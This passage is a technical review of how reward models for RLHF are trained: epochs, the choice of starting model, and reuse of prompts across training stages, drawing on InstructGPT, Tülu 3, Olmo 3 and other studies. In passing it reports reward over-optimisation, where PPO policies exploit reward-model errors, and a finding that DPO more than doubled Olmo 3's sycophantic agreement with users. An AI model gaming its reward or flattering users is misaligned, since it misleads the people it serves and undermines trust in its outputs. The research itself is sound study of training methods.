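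Overfitting the reward model had little effect on PPO in their experiments. At the highest learning rate, going from one epoch to three lowered the reward model's benchmark score from 55.6 to 49.8, but the policies trained against the two models averaged 60.7 and 60.2 on nine standard tests. However, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each PPO experiment, which can hide damage that appears later in training. The extra epochs did more harm when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers, lowering the average from 51.5 to 48.0.

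### Why the results differ

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. OpenAI reported validation loss, while Singhal and colleagues reported accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model gets seven out of ten held-out pairs right, with a gap of 0.8 between the scores in every pair. If further training triples every gap to 2.4, accuracy stays at 70 per cent, but the average loss rises from 0.61 to 0.81, which is worse than giving every answer the same score. The two results are therefore compatible.

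The useful number of epochs also depends on the learning rate. At a low rate, one epoch may end before the model has learned what it can from the data, so a second helps. At a high rate, the model may learn most of it in the first epoch, and another mainly adds memorisation. This fits Malik and colleagues' results. Cohere's first stage used a peak rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the highest in Malik and colleagues' table, though rates aren't fully comparable between projects with different models and batch sizes.

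Datasets also differ in how often they repeat an answer within an epoch. In Community Alignment, users picked the best of four answers, and Verhoeven and colleagues paired it with each of the other three, so the preferred answer appears in three pairs. They don't mention grouping the pairs by prompt, as OpenAI did. Their "one epoch" already includes some of the repetition that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

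A model can overfit only if it can memorise its training data. *OR Else* trained a small network of about a million parameters on top of a frozen language model, and after three epochs it ranked only 60 to 61 per cent of its own training pairs correctly. Singhal and colleagues trained much more capable models, but the score gaps for most training pairs stayed close to zero between the second and fifth epochs, so these models don't seem to have memorised much either.

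Disagreement between labellers makes memorisation more harmful. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so many comparisons could have gone the other way with a different labeller. A model that fits all of them has to learn individual judgements that won't carry over to new prompts. The Tülu data came from an AI judge, GPT-4o, whose labels may be more consistent. This could be another reason a second epoch helped there at the two lower learning rates.

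Verhoeven and colleagues studied which pairs a reward model memorises. They trained 25 models on different subsets of each dataset, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from five. For each pair, they compared the probability that the two groups of models gave to the user's actual choice. The difference was largest for pairs where users judged one answer clearly better. Models trained on such a pair became very confident about it, but showed no special confidence in equally clear pairs they hadn't seen. The loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens, even when the order is already right. The models also had to memorise exceptions to simple patterns, such as cases where the user preferred the shorter answer. The researchers measured memorisation only after three epochs, so it is unclear how much of it happened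 in the first.

One remedy is to soften the labels so that training doesn't keep pushing the scores of the two answers further apart. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) updates the labels after each epoch, moving them from the labeller's all-or-nothing judgement towards the probability that the model predicts. If the model gives the preferred answer a 70 per cent chance of being better, the target for that pair drops below 100 per cent.

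One epoch is a sensible default for a team training its own reward model, and a second is worth testing at a low learning rate. The one-epoch and two-epoch models should come from separate runs. If the learning rate falls over the whole run, as InstructGPT's did, it is still high halfway through a two-epoch run, so a checkpoint from that point will probably be worse than a finished one-epoch model. The team should compare loss and accuracy on held-out prompts, and prefer the one-epoch model if the second epoch maintains accuracy but increases loss.

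## Which model the reward model should start from

A reward model begins as a copy of a trained language model with a new output layer. Most projects copy the SFT model, and Malik and colleagues describe this as standard practice for a project's first reward model. Few projects test the alternatives, which include the base model, a model trained further after SFT, and a model from another developer.

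### The reasons for copying the SFT model

One reason to start from the SFT model is that it already handles the prompt format. It has learned to follow a request with an answer and to end the answer with a marker. A reward model copied from it can use the comparisons to learn which answers people prefer, while a copy of the base model may also have to learn the format from those comparisons.

The policy also starts from the SFT model, so the reward model's hidden states come from a network trained on the kind of text the policy will write. This could make differences between the policy's answers easier to detect. But a reward model must also recognise bad answers, and a base model has seen far more bad writing than the SFT demonstrations contain.

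The last reason concerns PPO's value function, which predicts at every token the score the finished answer will get. Huang and colleagues start it from the reward model, as OpenAI did, and cite a 2023 finding by Noukhovitch and colleagues that this improves the first updates and helps the policy keep its other abilities. Because the value function processes the policy's answer token by token, this works best if the reward model and the policy split text into tokens the same way. Starting the reward model from either the SFT model or the base model guarantees this.

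The value function's first predictions are still poor, because reward-model training uses only the score at the end of the answer. The useful part of the copy is probably its hidden states, from which PPO can quickly train better predictions.

### What InstructGPT's reward model started from

Ouyang and colleagues write in the main text of the InstructGPT paper that they started the reward model from the SFT model. But in an appendix, they explain that the final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including DROP, MultiNLI and Winogrande, most of which test reading comprehension or reasoning. They used this model "mostly for historical reasons" and found similar results when they started from GPT-3 or the SFT model.

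The reward model behind the published results started from a model that had supervised fine-tuning on other tasks rather than on the labellers' demonstrations. Those tasks mostly have short, checkable answers and look little like customers' requests.

The appendix gives no figures for the comparison, and "similar results" could refer to the reward model's validation loss or to the quality of the policies trained against it. All three starting points were GPT-3 models with the same pretraining and tokens as the policy. The remark is some evidence that a reward model can skip the SFT stage, but only for reward models that share the policy's pretraining.

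### Why one 6B model served every policy

OpenAI trained policies with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters against the same 6B reward model. For the 1.3B and 175B policies, the reward model therefore could not have started as a copy of the policy's own SFT model.

The instability of the 175B reward model mattered mainly because the value function would start from that model. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. They also required much less compute during PPO, which uses four networks: the policy, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value function. For the 1.3B policy, these networks have 14.6 billion parameters in total if the reward model and value function are 6B models, and about 353 billion if they are 175B models.

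Using the same reward model and value function size also made it easier to see how the policy's size affected its performance. The drawback is that an error in the reward model could affect all three policies in the same way.

### The 2024 reproduction on summaries

Huang and colleagues followed the older summarisation recipe with Pythia, a family of open models. They fine-tuned each model on 116,722 Reddit posts with human summaries, replaced its output layer, and trained the model for one epoch on 92,858 comparisons. They repeated this with four random seeds and averaged the results.

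| Reward model | Accuracy on Reddit posts | Accuracy on news articles | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

The reward models were trained only on Reddit posts but did about as well on news articles. The Reddit validation set was also a demanding test, because its summaries came from 241 different pairings of sources, compared with 47 in training.

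The 1B model's low agreement with GPT-3.5 is a reason to avoid very small reward models. Two of the 1B PPO runs also over-optimised, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time. These results suggest that it was sensible for OpenAI to pair its 1.3B policy with a larger reward model. But every reward model in the reproduction started from an SFT model, so the accuracies cannot show whether that starting point helped.

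The original paper gives the spread of the new output layer's initial random weights as 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the size of the hidden state. In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues call this a typo for 1/√(*d* + 1). The two agree if the original figure is a variance and the corrected one is a standard deviation. Using the original figure as a standard deviation makes the initial weights about 64 times too small when *d* is about 4,100.

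### Comparing 40 starting models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) ran the first broad test of this choice in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers. They treated Llama 3 as the default because half of the 30 highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 had started from a Llama 3 model.

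The researchers trained each model in two ways. One used the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons. The other, called regression, trained the model to predict people's ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, then combined the predictions into a single score. They searched for a good learning rate for each model separately, so that no model scored worse just because a shared rate suited it badly.

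Within each of three size groups, the best alternative beat the Llama 3 model by 3 to 14 percentage points. The table lists some of the scores, all for chat versions of the models.

| Starting model | Parameters | Bradley–Terry | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2B | 55.6 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6B | 69.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 56.9 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1B | 70.5 | 80.8 |
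| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0B | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6B | 76.1 | 86.5 |

Size explains part of the gap in the smallest group, where Gemma has twice as many parameters as Llama. In the middle group, the Qwen model scored 13.6 points higher with the Bradley–Terry loss despite being slightly smaller, so size cannot explain that gap. The same two models were only 3.1 points apart with regression, so how much a better starting model helps depends heavily on how the reward model is trained.

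The best starting model also depends on the preference data. Ahrabian and colleagues used one small dataset, while Malik and colleagues used the Tülu data, with about 270,000 comparisons, and the Skywork data, with about 80,000. On Malik and colleagues' harder benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by 5.7 points with the Tülu data and by 6.0 with the Skywork data. With both datasets combined, Qwen led by half a point. A team therefore can't expect someone else's ranking of starting models to hold for its own comparisons.

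Trying every candidate takes a lot of compute. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU hours in their experiments. They looked for a quicker way to choose, using the candidates' scores on ordinary language-model tests. Many of these scores correlated strongly with reward-model accuracy but were poor at picking out the top few models. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better.

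### Whether the SFT stage improves accuracy

Both studies also compared reward models that started from different stages of the same model's training. Tülu 3 8B is useful for this because its developers released separate versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. All three versions descend from Llama 3.1 8B, as does Meta's chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

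| Starting model | RewardBench (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped in both studies, by 11.3 points in one and 3.3 in the other. Ahrabian and colleagues found most of the improvement in safety and difficult chat questions; the base model already scored 94 per cent on easy ones. The later training stages lowered accuracy in their study but made almost no difference in the other.

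The studies used different benchmarks and training losses, so the two gains are not directly comparable. The amount of data may still explain much of the difference. With few comparisons, a reward model has to rely on what its starting model already represents, while hundreds of thousands of comparisons can teach a base model some of what it lacks. InstructGPT's reward model was also trained on many comparisons, which could be why Ouyang and colleagues saw little difference between starting from GPT-3 and starting from the SFT model.

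### Accurate reward models that barely improved the policy

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is useful for PPO only if it leads to a better policy. Malik and colleagues tested whether it does by running PPO with 17 reward models. Every run started the policy from Tülu 3 8B SFT, took prompts from the Tülu preference data, and used a KL coefficient β of 0.05. They measured each policy's average score on nine standard tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

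The table groups the 17 reward models and gives the range of scores in each group. The last column gives the results of using the reward model only to choose the best of 16 answers, on a slightly different set of tests.

| Reward model's starting model and data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT or its RL version, with Tülu data included | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
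| Llama 3.1 Instruct, with Tülu data included | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, deliberately poor models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One of the deliberately poor models, with a benchmark score of 42.0, improved the policy as much as the best of them. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the scores of the resulting policies differed by only 1.2.

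In one comparison, Malik and colleagues changed only the model that the reward model started from. They trained one reward model from Llama Instruct and two from Tülu SFT, all on the Tülu data for one epoch at the same learning rate. The Llama-based one scored about 10 points higher on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it reached 56.4, while the other two policies reached 59.5 and 60.3. Reward models with matching settings produced policies up to 1.3 points apart, so the gap is probably more than chance. The gap remained when the researchers tried a weaker KL penalty with the Llama-based models.

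The two reward models trained only on Skywork data started from the right model, but their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. They were less useful, though they still raised the policy's score by 2.9 to 4.4 points. Their high benchmark average may also be misleading. The better of the two scored 22 points higher than the best reward model trained on Tülu data at spotting off-topic answers, but 11 points lower on factual accuracy. The tests of the policy depend more on facts than on staying on topic, so part of the shortfall may come from the content of the Skywork data rather than the mismatch in prompts.

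### Why choosing the best of 16 hid the problem

For the best-of-16 test, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from Tülu 3 8B SFT. Each reward model scored these same answers, and the one it scored highest counted as the response. Across 113 reward models, the results had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark scores. The Llama-based models did better on this test than any of the others, so they could evidently judge the starting policy's answers well, even though Tülu had written them.

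PPO requires more of the reward model, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Choosing the best of 16 can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely as before, and it cannot produce an answer that the starting policy would never write. PPO has no such limit. For an answer of 50 tokens, raising each token's probability by 6 per cent makes the whole answer about 18 times as likely. With β at 0.05, the penalty for making an answer 16 times as likely is 0.05 × log 16, or 0.14. An error that raises the answer's score by more than that can outweigh the penalty.

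The spread of the scores also matters in PPO, but it doesn't affect which of 16 answers comes first. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that a reward model's usefulness depends partly on how widely its scores vary between the policy's answers to the same prompt. A reward model can rank answers correctly and still give PPO little to learn from if the scores are nearly equal.

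The value function is another possible cause. If it starts from a Llama-based reward model, its hidden states come from a differently trained network, and its early predictions may be poor for a Tülu policy. Best-of-16 selection does not use a value function, so it would not reveal this problem. The experiments do not show which of these explanations is right.

The Skywork-only models did somewhat worse than most Tülu-trained ones even at choosing the best of 16, which fits with their training data being part of the problem. The Llama-based models, by contrast, were weak only under PPO.

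### Preferences that come with the starting model

One drawback of starting the reward model and the policy from the same model is that they may share the same biases. Malik and colleagues used reward models to score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own starting model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the researchers separated the models by training data.

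The starting model can also influence which values a reward model favours. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models based on Google's Gemma scored words about relationships, such as "love", higher than Llama-based ones did, while Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words.

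Llama and Gemma reward models were trained on identical comparisons with identical settings to check that the training data was not responsible for the gap between them. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen.

The answers are only one word long, and the researchers did not train policies against their reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant is uncertain. But the result matters for a team that starts its reward model from a copy of its SFT model. If the policy already leans towards certain values, a reward model built from the same model is less likely to correct it, particularly when there are few comparisons. A reward model from another family might detect errors that models in the policy's family share, which makes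 it more useful for checking the policy than for training it.

### SFT or a shared origin

The PPO results suggest that the reward model should be closely related to the policy, and that sharing a base model is not enough. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT come from the same base model and have both been through supervised fine-tuning, but the Llama-based reward models still did not work well. The successful reward models shared Tülu's particular SFT stage with the policy. They did not have to start from the same checkpoint as the policy, since two started from the later RL version and led to policies scoring 59.8 and 59.9.

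A reward model from another family can sometimes work. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, using answers from a wide range of models, and then fine-tuned it on human rankings. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3 per cent, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 64.5 to 70.5. Llama and Qwen are separate families, so at least one of these models came from a different family than the reward model. However, the reward model scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt, which InstructGPT's reward model did not have. The reference may make the reward model depend less on preferences inherited from its starting model.

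No experiment separates the effect of the reward model having been through SFT from the effect of it sharing an origin with the policy. Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from the Llama base model, which shares the policy's pretraining and has had no SFT, but they did not use that reward model in PPO. They also used only one starting policy, so the Llama Instruct reward models might have worked poorly for training any policy, including one that started from Llama Instruct itself.

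A direct test would train three reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the base model, the policy's own SFT model, and the same base model fine-tuned on different demonstrations. If PPO produced equally good policies with the first and second reward models, the reward model would not need an SFT stage. If the third did as well as the second, the reward model could start from any good SFT model. Repeating the test with a policy that started from the other SFT model would show whether the best starting point for the reward model depends on the policy's.

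For now, the policy's own SFT model is the safest starting point for the reward model. Malik and colleagues similarly advise teams considering another group's high-scoring reward model to copy its training recipe rather than use the model itself. A team can apply that recipe to its own SFT model and check the result with PPO before relying on the benchmark score.

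## Whether later stages should reuse earlier prompts

After supervised fine-tuning, a team can have labellers rank new answers to the prompts that already have demonstrations, or it can find other prompts for them. The team faces the same choice before reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts in InstructGPT's later stages were new to the SFT model, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether that helped. Some later projects have reused earlier prompts, and others have used new ones.

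### How memorised answers weaken comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrated answer to each prompt. With enough training, the model may reproduce that answer almost word for word every time, so labellers would have little basis for ranking its outputs.

Suppose a model copies the demonstration with probability *p* whenever it answers a prompt from its training data. If it writes two answers independently, both are copies with probability *p*², exactly one is with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and neither is with probability (1 − *p*)².

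| Chance of copying | Two copies | One copy | No copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

If both answers in a pair are copies of a labeller's answer, the reward model learns nothing from comparing them. If only one is a copy, the pair contains information, but it compares a labeller's answer with the model's own, so the reward model may mostly learn to recognise the labellers' style. Pairs without copies are the most useful, because PPO requires a reward model that can distinguish between the model's own answers.

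How often a model copies depends on its training. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), a fine-tuned model memorised 9 per cent of one dataset (319 of 3,526 examples). At that rate, copying would spoil few comparisons. The share could be much higher for a model like InstructGPT's SFT baseline, which made 16 passes through its demonstrations. In the 2024 experiments, models were more likely to retain memorised examples after reinforcement learning when a stronger KL penalty kept the policy closer to the fine-tuned model.

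Memorised answers also weaken the training signal in reinforcement learning, since GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If a model solves a maths problem half the time, eight attempts will all earn the same reward in less than 1 per cent of cases. If it has memorised the solution and succeeds 98 per cent of the time, all eight will be right in 85 per cent of cases.

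### What reuse saves

The simplest reason to reuse prompts is a shortage of them. A team with 10,000 prompts could write demonstrations for half and rank answers to the other half, or it could do both for all 10,000. The second plan gives twice as much data of each kind but doubles the labelling cost. A team with plenty of prompts and little money for labels gains almost nothing from reuse.

Another reason to reuse prompts is that the reward model's scores are most reliable on prompts like those in its training data, so using the same prompts for PPO should make the rewards more accurate. This reason doesn't apply to reusing supervised fine-tuning prompts for reward modelling.

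### Tülu 3's test of used and unused prompts

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) ran the most direct test of sharing prompts between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. Its SFT data was sampled from public datasets, which left many of their prompts unused. The test compared 100,000 prompts that the SFT model had trained on with unused prompts from the same datasets.

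To turn prompts into comparisons, the researchers had four language models, picked at random from a larger pool, answer each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. They then trained the SFT model on the comparisons with DPO.

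The unused prompts gave slightly better results. Both sets came from the same sources, so the subject or style of the prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. But the test is a weak check on the memorisation argument, because most of the answers came from models that had never trained on Tülu's demonstrations. In the final Tülu 3 data, 83 per cent of the comparisons on reused SFT prompts had no answer from the Tülu model. InstructGPT's labellers mostly ranked answers from the supervised models, so memorisation could have done more harm there. The test also used DPO, so it does not show how reused prompts affect a separate reward model.

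Despite this result, Lambert and colleagues still reused some earlier prompts. Their best mix for the 8B model had 271,409 comparisons, about half of them on prompts labelled as reused from supervised fine-tuning. For the 70B model, the share was 40 per cent. They concluded that combining reused and new prompts seemed to work best.

Their experiments with different mixes give only weak support for that conclusion. One mix of reused SFT prompts, instruction-following prompts and prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset averaged 61.83 on their tests. They then added prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Adding only WildChat prompts from the SFT data gave an average of 62.27, while adding both those and unused WildChat prompts gave 61.55, the opposite of what one would expect from the first test.

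These differences may be mostly noise. The results appear to list the mix with reused WildChat prompts twice, at 62.27 and 61.25. If these are two runs of the same experiment, chance can move the average by a full point, more than any of the differences between used and unused prompts. If one entry is a misprint, it is unclear which mix it describes. Almost every mix also included the reused SFT prompts, so the results cannot show how well a mix of only new prompts would do.

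### New answers to old prompts

Reusing a prompt is less of a problem if each new example contains a new answer. Lambert and colleagues tested what happens when the answers are reused too. They took UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and paired the existing answers to each prompt in every possible way. This expanded the data from 64,000 comparisons to 383,000.

The larger dataset performed about the same on average, but slightly worse on DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. By contrast, adding comparisons with new prompts clearly improved several scores. This fits with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated.

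New answers to the same prompts can be much more valuable, at least as demonstrations. Hou and colleagues found that their supervised models did better outside maths with several answers per problem than with one. They had a language model label the method in each solution, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. The extra solutions taught the model different ways to solve a problem, whereas the extra UltraFeedback pairs only combined existing answers in new ways.

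Several demonstrations per prompt should also reduce memorisation, because no single answer is the correct continuation. But in an earlier paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), adding varied, imperfect attempts to the training data for an arithmetic card game did not help the supervised model handle unfamiliar versions of the game. The paper attributed the memorisation to supervised fine-tuning itself. Hou and colleagues' results count against that explanation, though they come from maths problems rather than the card game.

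The source of the answers also matters. Lambert and colleagues built three sets of comparisons on prompts from the SFT data. In the first, all answers came from other models. In the second, one answer in every pair was on-policy, meaning it came from the SFT model. The third combined both kinds of pairs. Including on-policy answers gave better results than using only other models' answers.

This is better evidence on memorisation than the test of used and unused prompts, because the SFT model answered prompts it had already trained on and its answers were still useful. However, each answer was paired with one from a different model, so even an exact copy of a demonstration could be compared with another model's answer. In an InstructGPT ranking, several answers could be near-copies of the same demonstration.

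### Olmo 3's return to reused prompts

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu 3, again took most of its preference prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data. The Instruct version had about 2.15 million prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 260,000 for DPO. About 9 per cent of the DPO prompts came from two datasets absent from the fine-tuning data, and another 6 per cent from collections that appear only in the preference data.

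The researchers studied the answers and did not repeat Tülu 3's test of the prompts. They first updated the Tülu 3 procedure with a newer judge and better models to write the answers, but the resulting model averaged 55.4, compared with 55.5 for one trained on their older preference data. They suspected that the models writing the answers were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers were too similar.

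Two changes to the same procedure helped. Including answers from weaker models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. A much simpler method, with no judge, did about as well. It took every preferred answer from a 32B model and every rejected answer from a 0.6B model, and the average was 57.6. Combining this data with the judged comparisons gave 60.4.

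The failed update resembles the problem with memorised answers, because in both cases the model learns little from comparing two answers of nearly equal quality. A new prompt would not necessarily fix that. Increasing the contrast between answers improved Olmo 3 by 2 points, while Lambert and colleagues described the benefit of unused prompts as slight. A team that can make only one of these changes should probably increase the contrast.

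The reasoning version of Olmo 3 is another example. More supervised fine-tuning on a 32B model's answers made it worse, but DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, improved it. The model could no longer learn from imitating the answers, but it could still learn from the difference between better and worse ones.

However, a large contrast can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the judged comparisons led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs from the large and small models. Model size is an easy substitute for a judgement of quality, but a large model's answers also differ from a small one's in other ways, and DPO can reinforce those differences too.

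Olmo 3 also shows that prompts are not always scarce. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 comparisons, though scores on a maths test kept improving with more. The researchers could have held back 100,000 prompts for the preference stage by removing less than 5 per cent of the SFT data.

### Prompts the reward model has not seen

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained 8B and 14B reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning. They used completely separate prompts for the two stages so that the models could not fall back on memorised answers. But in the round that used a learned reward model, they took all their prompts from the reward model's training data.

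They did this because the reward model gave inaccurate or misleading scores on kinds of prompts it had not trained on, and training often became unstable or collapsed when they included such prompts. They also found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better, and chose one with 72 billion parameters.

The reward model trained on 82,000 comparisons, and the policy trained for about 800 steps with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts prompts, the run needed about 102,000 prompts, so the average prompt must have come up more than once. The policy wrote new answers each time, and this amount of repetition did not prevent large gains. The 8B model that can answer with or without visible reasoning improved from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

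Some rewards were unreliable even on familiar prompts. Wang and colleagues also removed prompts about maths and competitive programming, because programs can check those answers more reliably than a reward model can score them. Leaving in the maths prompts had lowered the score on a 2025 maths competition by 2 per cent. The same 8B model's score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, fell from 70.8 to 50.1 during this round. The researchers attribute this fall partly to a conflict between the qualities that the reward model scores highly and following instructions strictly.

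Their warning about unfamiliar prompts may also be too strong for InstructGPT. They trained without a KL penalty, while InstructGPT used one, which would at least have slowed the damage from wrong scores.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives a more controlled comparison by running PPO with the same reward models on three sets of prompts: the GSM8K training set, a mix of maths prompts from various sources, and a random sample of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. With a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the policy did worse when trained on either set of maths prompts than on the UltraFeedback prompts. With 70B reward models, the GSM8K prompts led to large gains, and the best policy's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46 to 62 per cent.

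Unfamiliar prompts can therefore help if the reward model is good enough to score the answers. Part of that gain came from training on prompts very similar to the test prompts, so it does not show that new prompts are better in general. The loss with the 13B model is more relevant to InstructGPT, whose reward model had 6 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues' results with mismatched prompts are consistent with that loss, although their preference data also differed in content.

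Anthropic combined reused and new prompts when it trained an assistant with reinforcement learning in 2022. It reused 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and added 369,000 that a large language model generated from about ten good human prompts at a time. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were therefore new to the reward model, but the policy learned about as efficiently from the new prompts as from the human ones.

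### Familiar kinds of prompts and familiar prompts

A reward model can meet something unfamiliar in two ways. The prompt may be unlike those in its training data, or the policy may write an unusual answer to an ordinary prompt. The KL divergence separates the two exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{RL}\,\pi \,\|\, p_{RM}\,\pi_0\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{RL} \,\|\, p_{RM}\big) + E_{x\sim p_{RL}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

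Here *p*<sub>RL</sub> is the distribution of prompts in reinforcement learning, and *p*<sub>RM</sub> is the distribution of prompts in the reward model's training data. π is the current policy, and π<sub>0</sub> is the model that wrote the answers for the labellers to rank. The left side measures how much the prompts and answers in reinforcement learning differ from those the reward model was trained on. The first term on the right depends only on the prompts, and the second depends on the answers.

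PPO's KL penalty limits the second term, at least if π<sub>0</sub> is close to the SFT model. The first term depends only on how the team chooses its prompts, so the penalty doesn't affect it. Reusing the reward model's prompts brings the first term to zero, but so does drawing new prompts at random from the same source, because the distributions describe the kinds of prompts a source produces, not the particular prompts in the training data.

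The findings on prompts do not conflict, because the studies tested different kinds of new prompts. Lambert and colleagues compared used and unused prompts from the same datasets, and the unused ones gave slightly better results. Wang and colleagues had trouble with prompts that were unlike the reward model's training data. Anthropic's generated prompts were new but imitated human ones. A team can therefore use new prompts for PPO without making the reward model's scores less reliable, as long as it draws them from the same sources as the comparisons.

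New prompts from a familiar source carry a small extra risk, because a reward model usually ranks answers a little less accurately outside its training data. Accuracy on the validation prompts measures this drop directly. Reused prompts carry a different risk, because Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models make very confident predictions about pairs they have memorised. If the policy produces an answer close to the one that labellers preferred, the reward model may score it too highly and steer the policy towards repeating it.

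Reusing prompts also cannot keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this argument mathematically. If a reward model cannot match human judgement perfectly, training produces the compromise that works best for the initial policy's answers. Once the policy changes, a different compromise would be better, so even unlimited comparisons of the original answers may not lead to the best policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise treats errors on unfamiliar answers as a main cause of over-optimisation, and notes that such answers become more common as training continues. The remedy is to have labellers rank the new policy's answers, whichever prompts the team uses.

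### Reusing SFT prompts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on the SFT prompts combines the memorisation problem with the risk of training too narrowly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) encountered this with two 7B maths models in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole answer. Each maths model wrote 16 solutions to every question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions that the reward model scored highest.

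At first, the researchers used only the GSM8K and MATH training questions, which both policies had already seen during supervised fine-tuning. Test results improved only modestly. The researchers suspected overfitting and added 12,500 new questions. With their best reward model, one policy then improved from 77.9 to 79.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 32.5 per cent on MATH. The other gained 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on MATH.

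Zhang and colleagues give no scores for the runs without new questions, so it is impossible to tell how much the new questions helped. They also kept the old questions in the training data, so the second attempt had more data as well as newer data. The training method was also simpler than PPO, because the policy only imitated its best answers and never learned from the bad ones. The result is a reason for caution about reusing prompts, but it does not show how much reuse hurts performance.

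It also fits the distinction between new prompts and unfamiliar ones. The process reward model was trained on solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and the added questions were synthetic maths problems. These questions were new to the policy but similar enough to the reward model's training data for its scores to remain useful.

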